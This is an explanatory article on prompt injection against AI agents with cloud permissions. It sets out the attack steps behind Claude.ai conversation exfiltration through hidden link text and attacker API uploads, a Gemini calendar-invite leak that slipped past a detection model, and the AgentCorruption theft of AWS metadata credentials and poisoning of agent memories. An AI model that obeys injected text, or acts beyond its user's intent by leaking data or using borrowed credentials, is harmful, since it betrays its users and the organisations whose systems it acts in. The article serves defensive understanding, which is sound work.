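# Prompt injection against AI agents that hold cloud credentials, and how it differs from prompt injection against chatbots

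## Prompt injection, agents and cloud permissions

Prompt injection is an attack on software built on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow instructions the attacker is not entitled to give. In a chatbot, the damage is mostly a bad answer or a leaked conversation. But companies also run models as agents, in a loop where the model produces tool calls and the surrounding software carries them out. Many agents work inside a company's cloud account, alongside its rented machines, storage and databases, and have an identity there with its own permissions. An attacker whose injection succeeds against such an agent can read whatever that identity can read, and in bad cases can gain further permissions or create and destroy infrastructure.

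Understanding these attacks requires knowing why a model acts on text from untrusted sources and how a cloud provider decides what a program may do.

### One stream of text

The term "prompt injection" dates from 12 September 2022. A day earlier, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which he asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to skip the translation and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, and did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain such tricks. Simon Willison, a software engineer, saw a security problem for anyone building products on prompts like these. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) proposed the name by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on websites.

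Programs query databases in a language called SQL. If a website builds a query by pasting a visitor's username into a line of SQL, a visitor can enter SQL commands instead of a name and the database will run them. This attack is called SQL injection. Parameterised queries prevent it by sending the query and the username separately, so the database engine never treats the username as a command. Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with one input for instructions and others for data, but one GPT-3 model already had separate inputs, and injections in the data input still worked. In *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, published four days after he coined the term, Willison (2022) admitted that he could beat SQL injection but had no reliable answer to prompt injection. By April 2023 he thought that separating instructions from data would be extremely difficult, if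 not impossible, on the current architecture.

Prompt injection is hard to prevent because software joins the developer's instructions, the user's message and any document into a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), from which the model predicts the next token. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C contrasted this with a database, whose engine executes commands and stores data. A language model has no such division to enforce. He concluded that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as completely as they prevented SQL injection.

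Developers tag each stretch of text to show whether it comes from the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself, and they train models to give some of these sources more authority than others. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such tags as useful engineering practice but says they "do not create a hard security boundary". Researchers have tried to measure how well the tags work.

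Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, gave the property a formal definition. Write $g(s,d)$ for the distribution of a model's outputs given an instruction $s$ and some data $d$. Take a probe $x$, a short request unrelated to the task, and place it once among the data and once among the instructions. The separation score is the average difference in behaviour:

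$$\text{sep}(g)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)}\Big[D\big(g(s,\,x+d),\;g(s+x,\,d)\big)\Big]$$

Here $+$ joins two texts and $D$ measures how unlike two distributions are. A model that concatenates its two inputs scores zero because it receives the same text both times. The expectation cannot be computed for real models, so Zverev and colleagues used a proxy. In one of their 9,160 test items, the model is told to identify the sentiment of a business report that contains an unrelated question about the name for a group of crows. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model answered the question instead of analysing it. The proxy score is how often the expected word is absent when the question is in the data, counting only cases in which the word appears when the question is among the instructions.

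None of the tested models performed well, and better prompts or extra training either helped little or made the models less useful. In one example with no attacker, the model Phi-3-medium acted as an email client with instructions to summarise mail and ignore any requests inside it. A message about a team-building event asked for a confirmation, and the model issued the call to send one.

Those models dated from 2024. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied newer ones. They trained small classifiers, which they call role probes, on the models' internal activations, using ordinary web text wrapped in each kind of tag in turn so that only the tag differed. They then put text that sounded like a user inside the tags for tool output. In one model the probe rated it 87.6% user and 9.3% tool, so the style had outweighed the tag. Across 1,000 attempts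 to make agents send out data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least role confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

In the same work, Ye and colleagues gave agents a file of secrets and a web page to summarise. An ordinary injection in the page made the agent leak the file in 0–2% of runs, except on one small open model, where it worked in 26%. When the page also contained text that imitated the model's own reasoning, the success rates rose to 56–70%. Ye and colleagues attribute this to training that taught models to recognise familiar attacks but not to track where text comes from. The models were from the GPT-5 generation or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. Still, a defence that relies on recognising familiar attacks gives little assurance against new ones.

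### Direct and indirect injection

An attacker can inject a prompt directly, by typing it to the model, or indirectly, by planting it in something the model will read. Indirect injection requires no access to the model. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the CV.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the person attacking the model was the person using it. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that search engines and assistants had begun to give models web pages, emails and code written by strangers. For example, Bing Chat could read the current page from a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, and instructions on that page affected the model even when the user could not see them. They argued that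 giving retrieved text to a model is comparable to running arbitrary code. They sorted the possible harms into information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of availability. Under intrusion, they warned that a model connected to a company's systems could become a back door into them. This warning was largely a forecast in early 2023, since their demonstrations used chat search, code completion and synthetic applications.

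In jailbreaking, a user tricks a model into producing output that its maker forbids. Willison treats this as a separate issue from prompt injection. He complains that developers who equate the two dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model's maker, when the exposed data is often the developers' own.

### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by adding a harness, the software that runs the model's tool calls and holds its credentials and approval rules. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise this week's support tickets, which are stored in the cloud.

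1. The harness sends the model the employee's request, together with a description of the available tools, among them one that reads files from storage.
2. The model outputs a structured request with the name of the tool and its arguments, in this case the location of the tickets. Then it stops.
3. The harness carries out the request, using credentials that it holds.
4. The harness adds the result, the text of the tickets, to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
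5. The model outputs either a further tool request, which takes the loop back to step 3, or a final answer.

An indirect injection enters at step 4. One of the tickets contains instructions, which are now in the same sequence as the employee's request. If the model follows them, it next outputs a tool request chosen by the attacker. This request has the same form as any other, so the harness runs it unless a rule in ordinary code prevents that. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, its interface has no separate role for tool output and places results inside user messages, as blocks with their own type. Given what the role probes showed, a separate role tag might not have helped much.

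A developer can intervene at step 3, but only if the developer's own code runs the tool. For some tools, such as web search and code execution, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers. The model may then make several calls and read the results before the developer's application receives anything.

### Roles, policies and temporary credentials

A cloud customer controls rented machines, storage and databases by sending requests over the network to do things like start a machine, read a file or delete a database. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, programs sign each request with credentials, and AWS decides whether to allow it by evaluating policies, which are documents that define permissions.

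Programs normally use a role rather than an identity that belongs to one person. AWS's *IAM roles* (IAM stands for Identity and Access Management) defines a role as an identity with specific permissions that anyone who needs it can take on, or "assume". The role's permissions policy lists what it may do and to which resources, and its trust policy lists who may assume it. An agent or its code sandbox runs under a role called its execution role.

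A role has no password, so a program that assumes one receives temporary credentials, which are short-lived keys that let whoever holds them act as the role. AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM* gives their lifetime as a few minutes to several hours, after which AWS no longer accepts them. This limits the damage from a stolen key, but automated software can make many requests in a few hours. The program can also request new credentials as long as it still has permission.

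Virtual machines need credentials too. AWS's *IAM roles for Amazon EC2* (EC2 is the service that rents out virtual machines) explains that customers should not copy long-lived keys onto each machine, because such keys are hard to distribute safely and must be replaced regularly. Instead, the customer attaches a role to the machine, and programs on the machine fetch temporary credentials from the metadata service. This service has an internal address that is reachable only from the machine itself, according to AWS's *Retrieve the instance identity document for an EC2 instance*. AWS's *Unsecured Credentials* says that other providers use the same address by convention. AWS renews these credentials automatically and makes new ones available at least five minutes before the old ones expire, according to its *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*.

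This arrangement keeps outsiders from reaching the credentials, but any application on the machine can use them, including an agent that can run code or fetch URLs from it. For this reason, AWS warns customers about services that make web requests on someone else's behalf. An injected agent can become such a service and give away the machine's credentials.

What the credentials are worth depends on the policy. AWS's *Access levels in policy summaries* sorts every possible action into five levels:

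| Access level | What it allows | Example action |
|---|---|---|
| List | Finding out that a resource exists | ListBucket (list the files in a storage bucket) |
| Read | Reading contents without changing them | GetObject (read a file) |
| Tagging | Changing only the labels on a resource | TagRole |
| Write | Creating, changing or deleting resources | CreateBucket, PutObject, DeleteBucket |
| Permissions management | Changing who may do what | PutBucketPolicy (change access to a bucket) |

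Read access carries the risk most like that of a chatbot, which is that someone learns something they should not. Write access lets an attacker delete a company's databases or start machines that the company pays for. Permissions management access is more dangerous than its place in a policy document may suggest, because it can change whether any later request is allowed. AWS advises customers to restrict or regularly monitor policies that include it.

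The standard advice is least privilege, which means giving an identity only the permissions its task needs. But AWS acknowledges that customers who set up a role for a new application sometimes grant more permissions than it requires. Owners of agents are probably more tempted to do this, because they often cannot list the agent's tasks in advance.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named this kind of failure long before language models. It tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's operators had given a compiler permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. When one user gave the name of the billing file, the operating system let the compiler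 write to it because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the billing records were lost.

A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority tricks it into using that authority for them. In Hardy's example, a compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and could not specify which one to use for a given file. Hardy found no mistake in the code that wrote the debugging output, which had been correct until someone gave the compiler the licence.

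An agent with an execution role fits the description closely. The author of a support ticket has no rights in the company's cloud account, but the agent does. If the ticket's text leads the model to request a deletion, the harness signs the request with the role's credentials and sends it to AWS. The signature is valid and the policies that apply to the role allow the deletion, so AWS carries it out. AWS checks whether the role may take the action, but not which text led the model to request it. Like Tymshare's operating system, AWS has made no error by its own rules.

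Hardy's remedy is harder to apply to agents. He wanted to replace file names with capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and authorise the program to write to it. The compiler would use its own token for the statistics and the user's token for the debugging output. Because the user had no token for the billing file, the debugging output could not overwrite it. This works because the compiler's programmer can decide in advance whose token each step uses. In an agent, the model makes that choice at run time, based on text that an attacker can control. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He advises assuming that some injections will succeed and asking what the worst outcome would be if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

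### Blast radius

That worst outcome is commonly called the blast radius, which is everything an attacker can reach after taking over one agent, including through further roles and agents. Access through further roles is easy to miss when reading a policy, so it is worth defining exactly.

For a role $r$, let $P(r)$ be its permissions. For an agent, let $P(r)$ be the permissions of its execution role. Let $N(r)$ be the set of roles and agents that these permissions make it possible to assume or invoke. Start with the agent's own role, $r_0$, and add to the set in rounds:

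$$R_0=\{r_0\},\qquad R_{k+1}=R_k\cup\bigcup_{r\in R_k}N(r)$$

Stop at the first round that adds nothing, when $R_{k+1}=R_k$. The blast radius is the union of all permissions collected by then:

$$B=\bigcup_{r\in R_k}P(r)$$

In AWS, a role can be in $N(r)$ for several reasons. A program can use one role's temporary credentials to assume another role whose trust policy allows this, which AWS calls role chaining. The program may also have the PassRole permission, which AWS says lets an identity attach a role to a resource such as a new machine. The machine and any code the program's controller puts on it then act with that role. Permission to call another agent also counts.

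Suppose a company has three roles. TicketReader is the execution role of the agent that summarises support tickets. It can read the tickets, and it can also assume Deployer because somebody once wanted the agent to restart a stuck service. Deployer can start and delete machines, and it can attach Archivist to machines it starts. Archivist can read and delete the database backups.

- Round 0 contains TicketReader alone, and the attacker can read tickets.
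- Round 1 adds Deployer, and with it the power to start and delete machines.
- Round 2 adds Archivist, and with it the backups.
- Round 3 adds nothing, so the process stops.

An attacker who hijacks the agent that summarises tickets can therefore delete every backup. A reviewer who opened only TicketReader's policy would find read access and one extra line. If the company deletes that line, the process ends at round 0 and an attacker can only read tickets. If it removes only Deployer's right to attach Archivist, the backups are safe but the machines remain exposed.

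Taking the union of the roles' permissions is right because an attacker can switch between roles. A program that assumes a new role gives up its old permissions while it uses the new ones, but the attacker can return to the old role afterwards. AWS caps a chained session at one hour, but the attacker can still reach every role.

The definition overstates the danger in one respect, because an agent may have permission to call a second agent whose model does not follow the injected instructions. In other respects, a calculation from policy documents will understate the danger. A role that can manage permissions may be able to grant itself more, so the calculation has to include the permissions it could grant. If the agent can read a file containing a long-term key, the identity behind that key also belongs in $N(r)$, even though no policy mentions the connection.

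### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers a shorter, widely used test: no agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker who can get text into the input of an agent with all three can make it collect the private data and pass it on. Willison's example is a GitHub tool that could read issues filed by anyone, read private repositories, and publish proposed code changes. Vendors usually fixed such vulnerabilities by blocking the agent's way of sending data out.

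The trifecta is a sound test for leaks. If any of the three is missing, there is nothing worth stealing, no way for the attacker's text to arrive, or no way for the data to leave. But the post is explicitly about stealing data, and cloud permissions allow harms that don't require all three. To delete the backups in the example above, an attacker needs only a planted ticket and a chain of roles that ends in write access. The agent does not have to read anything private, and nothing has to leave the company. Likewise, an injected agent that starts a thousand machines runs up a bill even if they all sit idle. Willison does address spending elsewhere. In November 2025, after researchers showed how an injected coding tool could give away AWS keys, Willison recommended tying any keys that such tools can see to non-production accounts with strict spending limits.

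For destruction and spending, the risky combination is untrusted content and either write access or permissions management anywhere in the blast radius. Even for leaks, checking the agent's list of tools may not be enough to apply the trifecta. An agent with no tool for sending messages can still gain permission to change a storage bucket's access policy by assuming two roles in turn. If it makes the bucket public, the attacker can collect the data from outside.

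## What an injected chatbot can do: Claude.ai and Gemini

In early 2026, security companies published attacks on two widely used chatbots. One took past conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's web chatbot. The other took details of private meetings from Google Calendar through Gemini, Google's assistant. Both were demonstrations, and they give a baseline for judging the attacks on cloud agents. Six questions make the cases comparable:

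1. Whose authority did the attack use?
2. What could the attacker read?
3. What could the attacker change?
4. What could the attacker spend?
5. How long did the effect last?
6. Who could notice it?

Authority comes first because it shows whether the model acted as a confused deputy. Duration and visibility determine how much damage the attack does before someone stops it.

### A link that wrote part of the user's message

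*Three Vulnerabilities, One Click* (Luz, 2026) describes an attack on Claude.ai that began with a link. Luz leads research at Oasis Security, which sells tools for managing the identities of software and AI agents. Anyone can make a link that opens a new Claude.ai chat with text already in the message box, which is useful for sites that offer ready-made prompts. Luz found that certain HTML markup in such a link, which could contain instructions, did not appear in the box but still reached Claude when the user pressed Enter. In a harmless test, the box showed only a request to summarise the news, but the message also asked Claude for ten jokes about horses.

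This attack falls between direct and indirect injection. The attacker has no access to the victim's chat, but the planted text arrives inside the victim's own message. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* treats a similar case, in which an attacker persuades someone to paste in a malicious prompt, as direct injection. Tags that mark where text comes from don't help here, even if the model tracks sources perfectly, because the user did send the message.

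The attacker also had to get the victim to open the link. For this, Luz used an open redirect on claude.com, an Anthropic domain. An open redirect forwards visitors to any other address without checking it. Google requires the domain shown in an advertisement to match the domain of its link, and here both were claude.com. An attacker could therefore buy an advertisement that looked like the genuine search result for Claude but led to the prepared chat. Google also lets advertisers upload lists of email addresses or phone numbers, so the attacker could target particular people.

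### How the conversations got out

Luz limited the attack to a default chat, with no connections to email, files or company systems. Even there, Claude can search the user's past conversations. An injected instruction could make it summarise them into a profile of the user's work, health, finances and relationships, or fetch a conversation about a topic such as an upcoming merger. The attacker could also have Claude pick out the sensitive conversations.

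Sending the data out was harder. Claude.ai ran code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that could connect only to a short list of approved hosts. An attacker might also use Claude's tool for fetching web pages to send data out in a web address, but the tool was not available for the first message of a chat, and Claude refused to fetch addresses that looked suspicious.

But one of the approved hosts was Anthropic's own API, which developers' programs use to access its models. Each request to the API includes a key that identifies the developer's account. Luz first thought of having Claude send the stolen text as a prompt with the attacker's key, but Anthropic does not show account owners the prompts sent with their keys. The API can also store files, so Luz used an injection that presented a file upload as a programming exercise. Claude wrote one of the user's past prompts about health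 to a file and uploaded it to the attacker's account. The attacker could not download the file directly, but could open a new conversation through the API and ask Claude to read it out.

The attack thus drew on two people's authority. Claude used the user's access to search the conversations and the attacker's key to upload the file. Neither step broke a permission rule, since users may search their own chats and developers may upload files to their own accounts. Hardy's remedy of a separate token for each party would not have blocked the upload, because the attacker had supplied a valid one.

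### Which flaws Anthropic fixed, and when

Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, had already described the upload method in October 2025. In that version, the injection was in a document that the user asked Claude to summarise. Rehberger reported the problem to Anthropic on 25 October, and Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope. On 30 October, Anthropic told him that such flaws were in scope and that it should not have closed the report.

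The attack worked under a default network setting called "Package managers only", a name that few users would expect to allow uploads to other people's Anthropic accounts. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* notes, however, that the attack needed network access, which Anthropic turned on by default only for certain plans.

Rehberger suggested that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic later did roughly this in Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, after PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that the same method could take a user's files there. It added a proxy that inspects the agent's traffic to the API and rejects any request that does not use the session's own token. The proxy has to run alongside the agent because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a request made with the attacker's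 key from any other customer's request. Anthropic concluded that approving a domain also approves everything a program can do through it. Anthropic describes the proxy as a fix for Cowork, so it is unclear whether Claude.ai has the same protection.

Of the three flaws used in the March attack, Anthropic had fixed the hidden text in links by the time Luz published on 18 March 2026, and was still working on the redirect and the upload. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026), a summary last updated on 27 May, gave the same status. In July, Oasis Security's *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme* reported that Anthropic had since dealt with delivery through the redirect. The attack in that report used the upload again, and Oasis Security reported no fix for the upload.

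For Claude.ai, blocking the upload would have been the more valuable fix to make first, because it would also have stopped undiscovered injections from sending data out that way. Removing hidden text from links blocked only one way to inject instructions, and a malicious document like Rehberger's did not need such a link. Willison had observed that vendors usually block the route by which data leaves instead.

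### An instruction in a calendar invitation

In January 2026, the application security vendor Miggo published *Weaponizing Calendar Invites*, which describes an attack on Gemini that needed no sandbox and no stolen or borrowed key. To answer questions about a user's calendar, Gemini reads the titles, times, attendees and descriptions of events, and anyone who sends an invitation can write the description.

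1. The attacker sent the target an invitation with an instruction in its description. Nothing happened at this point.
2. Later, the user asked Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether they were free on Saturday. Gemini loaded the relevant events, including the attacker's.
3. Following the instruction, Gemini summarised the user's meetings for a chosen day, private ones included.
4. It then used its tool for creating calendar events to make a new one, with the summary in the description.
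5. It told the user that the time slot was free.

Miggo says that many companies' calendar settings would have let the attacker see the new event. Where the settings hid it, the theft would have failed because the attacker could not have read the summary. The leak therefore depended partly on a sharing setting unrelated to AI.

Miggo says the attack worked without any direct user interaction. That is a little strong, since the user had to ask Gemini about the calendar, but people ask a calendar assistant such questions all the time. Miggo also calls the attack an authorisation bypass, which describes the result well, although Google Calendar's permission checks did not have to fail. The attacker could not open the private meetings, but Gemini could, because it was working for their owner. It copied the meetings' details into an event that the attacker was allowed to open. This is another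 example of the confused deputy problem, but unlike in the Claude.ai attack, all the authority came from the victim.

Google already had a separate language model that looked for malicious prompts, but the instruction got past it. Miggo attributes this to the instruction's ordinary wording. Users may well ask an assistant to summarise their meetings and put the result in a new event. The request was malicious because a stranger had written it, and a filter that checks only the words cannot detect that. Google confirmed the flaw and fixed it, according to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*.

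### The six questions applied

| | Claude.ai | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Authority used | The user's for reading, the attacker's for the upload | The user's |
| What the attacker could read | Past conversations and what Claude remembered about the user | Meetings, including private ones |
| What the attacker could change | None of the user's data, in the attack as shown | The calendar, by adding events |
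| What the attacker could spend | At most some of the user's message allowance | At most some of the user's usage allowance |
| How long it lasted | One conversation, but the attacker kept the stolen file | The invitation and the new event stayed until someone deleted them |
| Who could notice | The user, after sending the message | The user, or anyone else who could open the new event |

The clearest difference from a cloud agent is that the attacker in both demonstrations could not run up a large bill, because neither gave access to a service that charges the user by usage.

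The Gemini attack could outlast the conversation. The malicious invitation stayed in the calendar, so a later question could presumably trigger it again. The Claude.ai injection had no similar way to persist, and Anthropic says that the container in which Claude.ai runs code lasts only for the session. But neither ending the session nor deleting the calendar event would have recovered the file or meeting details already stolen.

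In both cases, it was mostly up to the victim to detect the attack. The hidden text and Claude's response to it appeared in the conversation once the user sent the message, so an attentive user would have seen that something was wrong, but possibly after the upload. Anthropic's documentation, as quoted by Embrace The Red, advised users to monitor Claude and stop it if it accessed data unexpectedly, which is a lot to ask of someone who thinks they have requested a news summary. The Gemini user got a reply that answered the question, and to notice the attack they would have had to open an event they did not remember creating.

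Logs may not help much either. Anthropic warns that after an injection has made an agent send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Investigators would find no failed login or denied permission.

### Chatbots that are already agents

Both attacks relied on the loop that makes a model an agent, even though Claude.ai and Gemini are called chatbots. Claude searched past chats, wrote a file and ran a command to upload it. Gemini read a calendar and called a tool that writes to it. Chatbots and agents therefore differ in degree, and security depends on which tools the model has and whose permissions they use.

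An injected prompt can do more damage in Claude Desktop, Anthropic's application for personal computers, when the model has more tools. The attack that Oasis Security published in July also started with a link, but the application submitted the attacker's prompt as soon as the user clicked. On a standard installation, the attacker could again take past conversations. For users who had also installed Anthropic's Filesystem Server, an add-on that lets Claude read and write files on the computer, the same click could let the attacker run code on their computer.

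The add-on could ask the user to approve each change to a file, but Oasis Security found a way around this. The injected instruction did nothing until the user asked Claude to write a program. Claude then added code that connected to the attacker. Because the user had asked for the file, they approved the request to write it without knowing everything it contained.

Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.1.2321, so a prompt from a link now waits until the user sends it. The fix restores a check that did not stop the March attack, because the user pressed Enter. The check protects people only if they can see the whole prompt and read it before sending it.

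An injected chatbot can do more than give a bad answer, because even one person's account can give it control of physical devices. Hackread's *New Promptware Attack Hijacks User's Gemini AI Via Google Calendar Invite* covers an earlier attack by the security company SafeBreach, in which a calendar invitation made Gemini steal emails and control devices in the victim's home.

Still, in Miggo's attack Gemini could only act within one person's account. It could write to the calendar because the user could, and it had no way to take on another identity with different permissions, so the blast radius calculation stops at round 0. The calculation also stops there for the attack on Claude.ai in a default chat. Claude did use a second identity in that attack, but the identity belonged to the attacker and only gave access to what the attacker could already reach.

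That limit covers only what the assistant itself can do. According to *PromptFiction* (Luz, 2026), a user's conversation history can include source code, customer data and details of how a company secures its systems. If an engineer once pasted a password or a cloud key into a chat, an attacker who steals that conversation can use that credential without further use of the model.

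## One prompt that reached every agent in an AWS account

On 8 October 2026, Zenity Labs published an attack that it called AgentCorruption. Zenity Labs is the research group of Zenity, a company that sells security software for AI agents. The target was Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which AWS runs agents for its customers. The researchers sent one chat message to a public agent and received that agent's cloud credentials. With those credentials they could reach every other AgentCore agent in the same AWS account and region. (A region is one of the geographic areas into which AWS divides its data centres, so a customer with agents in two regions would have lost those in one.)

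Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) reports no known use of the attack by criminals. The attack is a demonstration, like those on Claude.ai and Gemini, but those two could reach only one person's account. In this one, the attacker started as an anonymous visitor and ended up with the company's internal agents, their source code and their users' conversations.

### From a chat message to a set of keys

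Zenity Labs' *Inside the Agent Stack* describes AgentCore as a managed service for building, deploying and orchestrating agents, aimed at developers who write their own code. Each agent runs in its own small virtual machine. A metadata service inside it gives out temporary credentials for the agent's execution role, as on an ordinary rented machine.

*AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how the researchers obtained the credentials. They built a simple agent with the Strands SDK, a software kit for writing agents, and gave it the kit's built-in tool for web requests. Then they asked the agent in the chat to fetch the metadata and send it to their server, and it did. The attack worked equally well when the agent had a tool for running shell commands.

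This was a direct injection, since the researchers typed the request themselves. The agent was a confused deputy because its web tool runs inside the machine and can contact the metadata service, which a website visitor cannot do. An attacker could presumably also plant the request in a web page for an agent to read, which would put at risk even agents that outsiders cannot chat with.

The virtual machine kept the agents apart as intended, but the researchers did not have to break out of it because the credentials also worked from their own computer. After that, the attack no longer needed the language model, since anyone with the credentials can sign requests and send them straight to AWS. In the attacks on Claude.ai and Gemini, the model had to carry out every step, and a refusal at any point would have ended the theft. Against AgentCorruption, a better-trained model or a filter on the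 chat could help only before the credentials were stolen. The credentials expire within hours, but an attacker can get a new set with one message as long as the agent keeps complying.

Blocking the agent's outgoing traffic would probably not have stopped the keys from leaking either. The owner of a public agent cannot block its replies to visitors, and a reply can contain the keys.

The researchers wrote the agent and gave it a general web tool, so the demonstration is only weak evidence of how often a company's production agent would follow such a prompt. An agent that can only look up orders in one database can't fetch the metadata, however its model responds to the prompt.

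### Two versions of the metadata service

AgentCore originally used version 1 of the metadata service, according to SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access*. Version 1 answers ordinary requests like those a browser sends to load a page, so a tool that can load a web page can also load the credentials. Security engineers call this type of attack server-side request forgery, because an outsider gets a server to send a request that the outsider could not send. It is much older than language models. A website that fetches a picture from any address a visitor enters can have the same weakness.

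In version 2, a program must first send a PUT request, a type that browsers do not use for loading pages, to get a session token. It must then include the token in a header, an extra labelled line, when it requests the credentials. Spcnet.it calls the PUT request "authenticated", but the program presents no password or key. The service gives a token to any program on the machine that sends a correctly formed request. Version 2 therefore blocks tools that cannot send such requests, but any other tool can still get the credentials, no matter who is directing it.

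For an agent, the protection depends on its tools. If nothing else blocks the address, the design of the two versions implies the following:

| Tool | Under version 1 | Under version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Search tool that contacts one fixed service | Credentials safe | Credentials safe |
| Page fetcher that accepts only an address | Credentials exposed | Credentials safe |
| Web tool that lets the model choose the request type and headers | Credentials exposed | Credentials exposed |
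| Shell or code execution | Credentials exposed | Credentials exposed |

Only the page fetcher benefits from the change. Developers often choose the more flexible web tool because many business services require a login key in a header. Someone who injects a prompt into an agent with that tool has to get it to make two requests instead of one. That is harder, since the model may refuse or make a mistake, but agents routinely carry out short sequences like this.

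Cornelißen quotes Zenity as saying, "The isolation failure is at the platform level, not the tool level", meaning that the platform let any outbound traffic from the virtual machine reach the metadata service. Cornelißen therefore says that AWS's move to version 2 of the metadata service makes entry harder, but does not say it prevents entry.

### What the default role allowed

When a customer did not write a role of their own, AgentCore agents ran under a default one, and Zenity found that its permissions covered AgentCore resources throughout the region. Cornelißen matches each permission with what the researchers did with it:

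| Permission in the default role | What the researchers did with it |
|---|---|
| DescribeLogGroups | Listed all agents in the region and the identifiers of their memories |
| Read access to all container repositories | Downloaded the agents' container images, including their source code |
| InvokeAgentRuntime | Called internal agents that were never meant to be public |
| ListActors, ListSessions, ListEvents | Read private conversations of all users |
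| CreateEvent, DeleteEvent | Altered conversation histories and long-term memory |
| GetSecretValue, GetResourceApiKey | Fetched keys and login secrets for connected services |

The order matters because an attacker starts out knowing nothing about the account, and the other permissions are useful only with the identifiers of its agents and memories. DescribeLogGroups only returns the names of groups of log files, so a reviewer would probably approve it, but those names were enough to find every agent and memory in the region.

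A container image packages a program with the files it needs to run. Customers bring their own code to AgentCore, so an attacker with an agent's image can see how the agent works, which instructions its developer gave it and which systems it contacts. The attacker would also get anything the developer left in the image by mistake, such as a key pasted into the code during testing. Cornelißen gives the scope of this permission as a wildcard, an asterisk that stands for any repository name. Read literally, it would also cover images of programs unrelated to agents.

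The researchers used the three permissions that begin with "List" to read what people had written to agents. AWS uses "List" as the name of the lowest of its five access levels, so someone checking a policy by its action names could easily have underrated these permissions too, assuming they only inventoried resources.

With these secrets, an attacker could also reach systems beyond AWS. For example, an agent that files customer requests in an outside sales system needs a key for that system, and the default role could fetch the keys of any agent in the region. Spcnet.it reports that the researchers also reached secrets in other agents' environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts.

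According to Cornelißen, the only new part of the chain was the first step, where a sentence in a chat is enough to start it. Cloud security teams have known the rest for years: a stolen machine role, too many permissions, and movement from one system to the next.

### The blast radius of one public agent

For both chatbots, the blast radius calculation stopped at round 0. Round 0 contains only the public agent's own role, $r_0$, but in AgentCorruption $P(r_0)$ already included the conversations, memories, images and stored keys of every agent in the region.

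Round 1 adds whatever the role can invoke or take on. Let $A$ be the set of AgentCore agents in the region, and $K$ the set of identities whose keys the role can fetch. Then $R_1$ contains at least $r_0$, $A$ and $K$, and the blast radius satisfies

$$B\supseteq P(r_0)\cup\bigcup_{a\in A}P(a)\cup\bigcup_{k\in K}P(k).$$

Suppose a company runs three agents. Helpdesk answers questions from the public and uses the default role. Payroll is internal, and its developer gave it a narrow role that can read the salary table and nothing else. Invoices is also internal, uses the default role and holds a key to an outside accounting service. An attacker steals Helpdesk's credentials.

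- Round 0 gives the attacker the conversations, memories and source code of all three agents, and the accounting key.
- Round 1 adds Payroll and Invoices, because Helpdesk's role can invoke them, and the identity behind the accounting key. The salary table and the company's accounts are now within reach.
- Round 2 adds nothing unless one of these opens a further door.

The salaries are exposed even though Payroll's developer correctly gave the agent a narrow role. That role limits what an attacker can do after taking over Payroll, but not who can call Payroll. Another team had put an agent on the company's website, and that agent's role allowed it to call Payroll. Giving every agent a separate copy of the default role would not have helped, because each copy would grant the same permissions. Spcnet.it recommends one role per agent, but this works only if each role also limits its agent to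 the specific resources it needs.

Payroll's model could still refuse a strange request. But the developer expected only colleagues to call Payroll, so a direct request from the attacker may be enough.

The definition of the blast radius is too narrow because it counts only the roles and agents that an attacker can assume or invoke. The default role could also write to other agents' memories, which lets an attacker influence an agent without invoking it. A reviewer calculating a blast radius should therefore include an agent in $N(r)$ if $r$ can change what that agent will later read.

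### Planted memories

Many agents keep a long-term memory so that users don't have to repeat themselves. Software saves facts or summaries from one session and adds those that seem relevant to the model's input in later sessions. The model receives these entries in the same stream of tokens as everything else, so an attacker who can write an entry can use it for indirect prompt injection.

An attacker can plant a false memory in two ways. Lu and Chen (2025), of Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, had already described how an indirect prompt injection can poison an agent's long-term memory, which requires the attacker's text to get past a model before it is stored. Zenity's researchers held credentials that allowed CreateEvent, so they wrote entries directly into other agents' memories, as ordinary software would, without having to persuade a model. With DeleteEvent, they could also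 remove genuine history.

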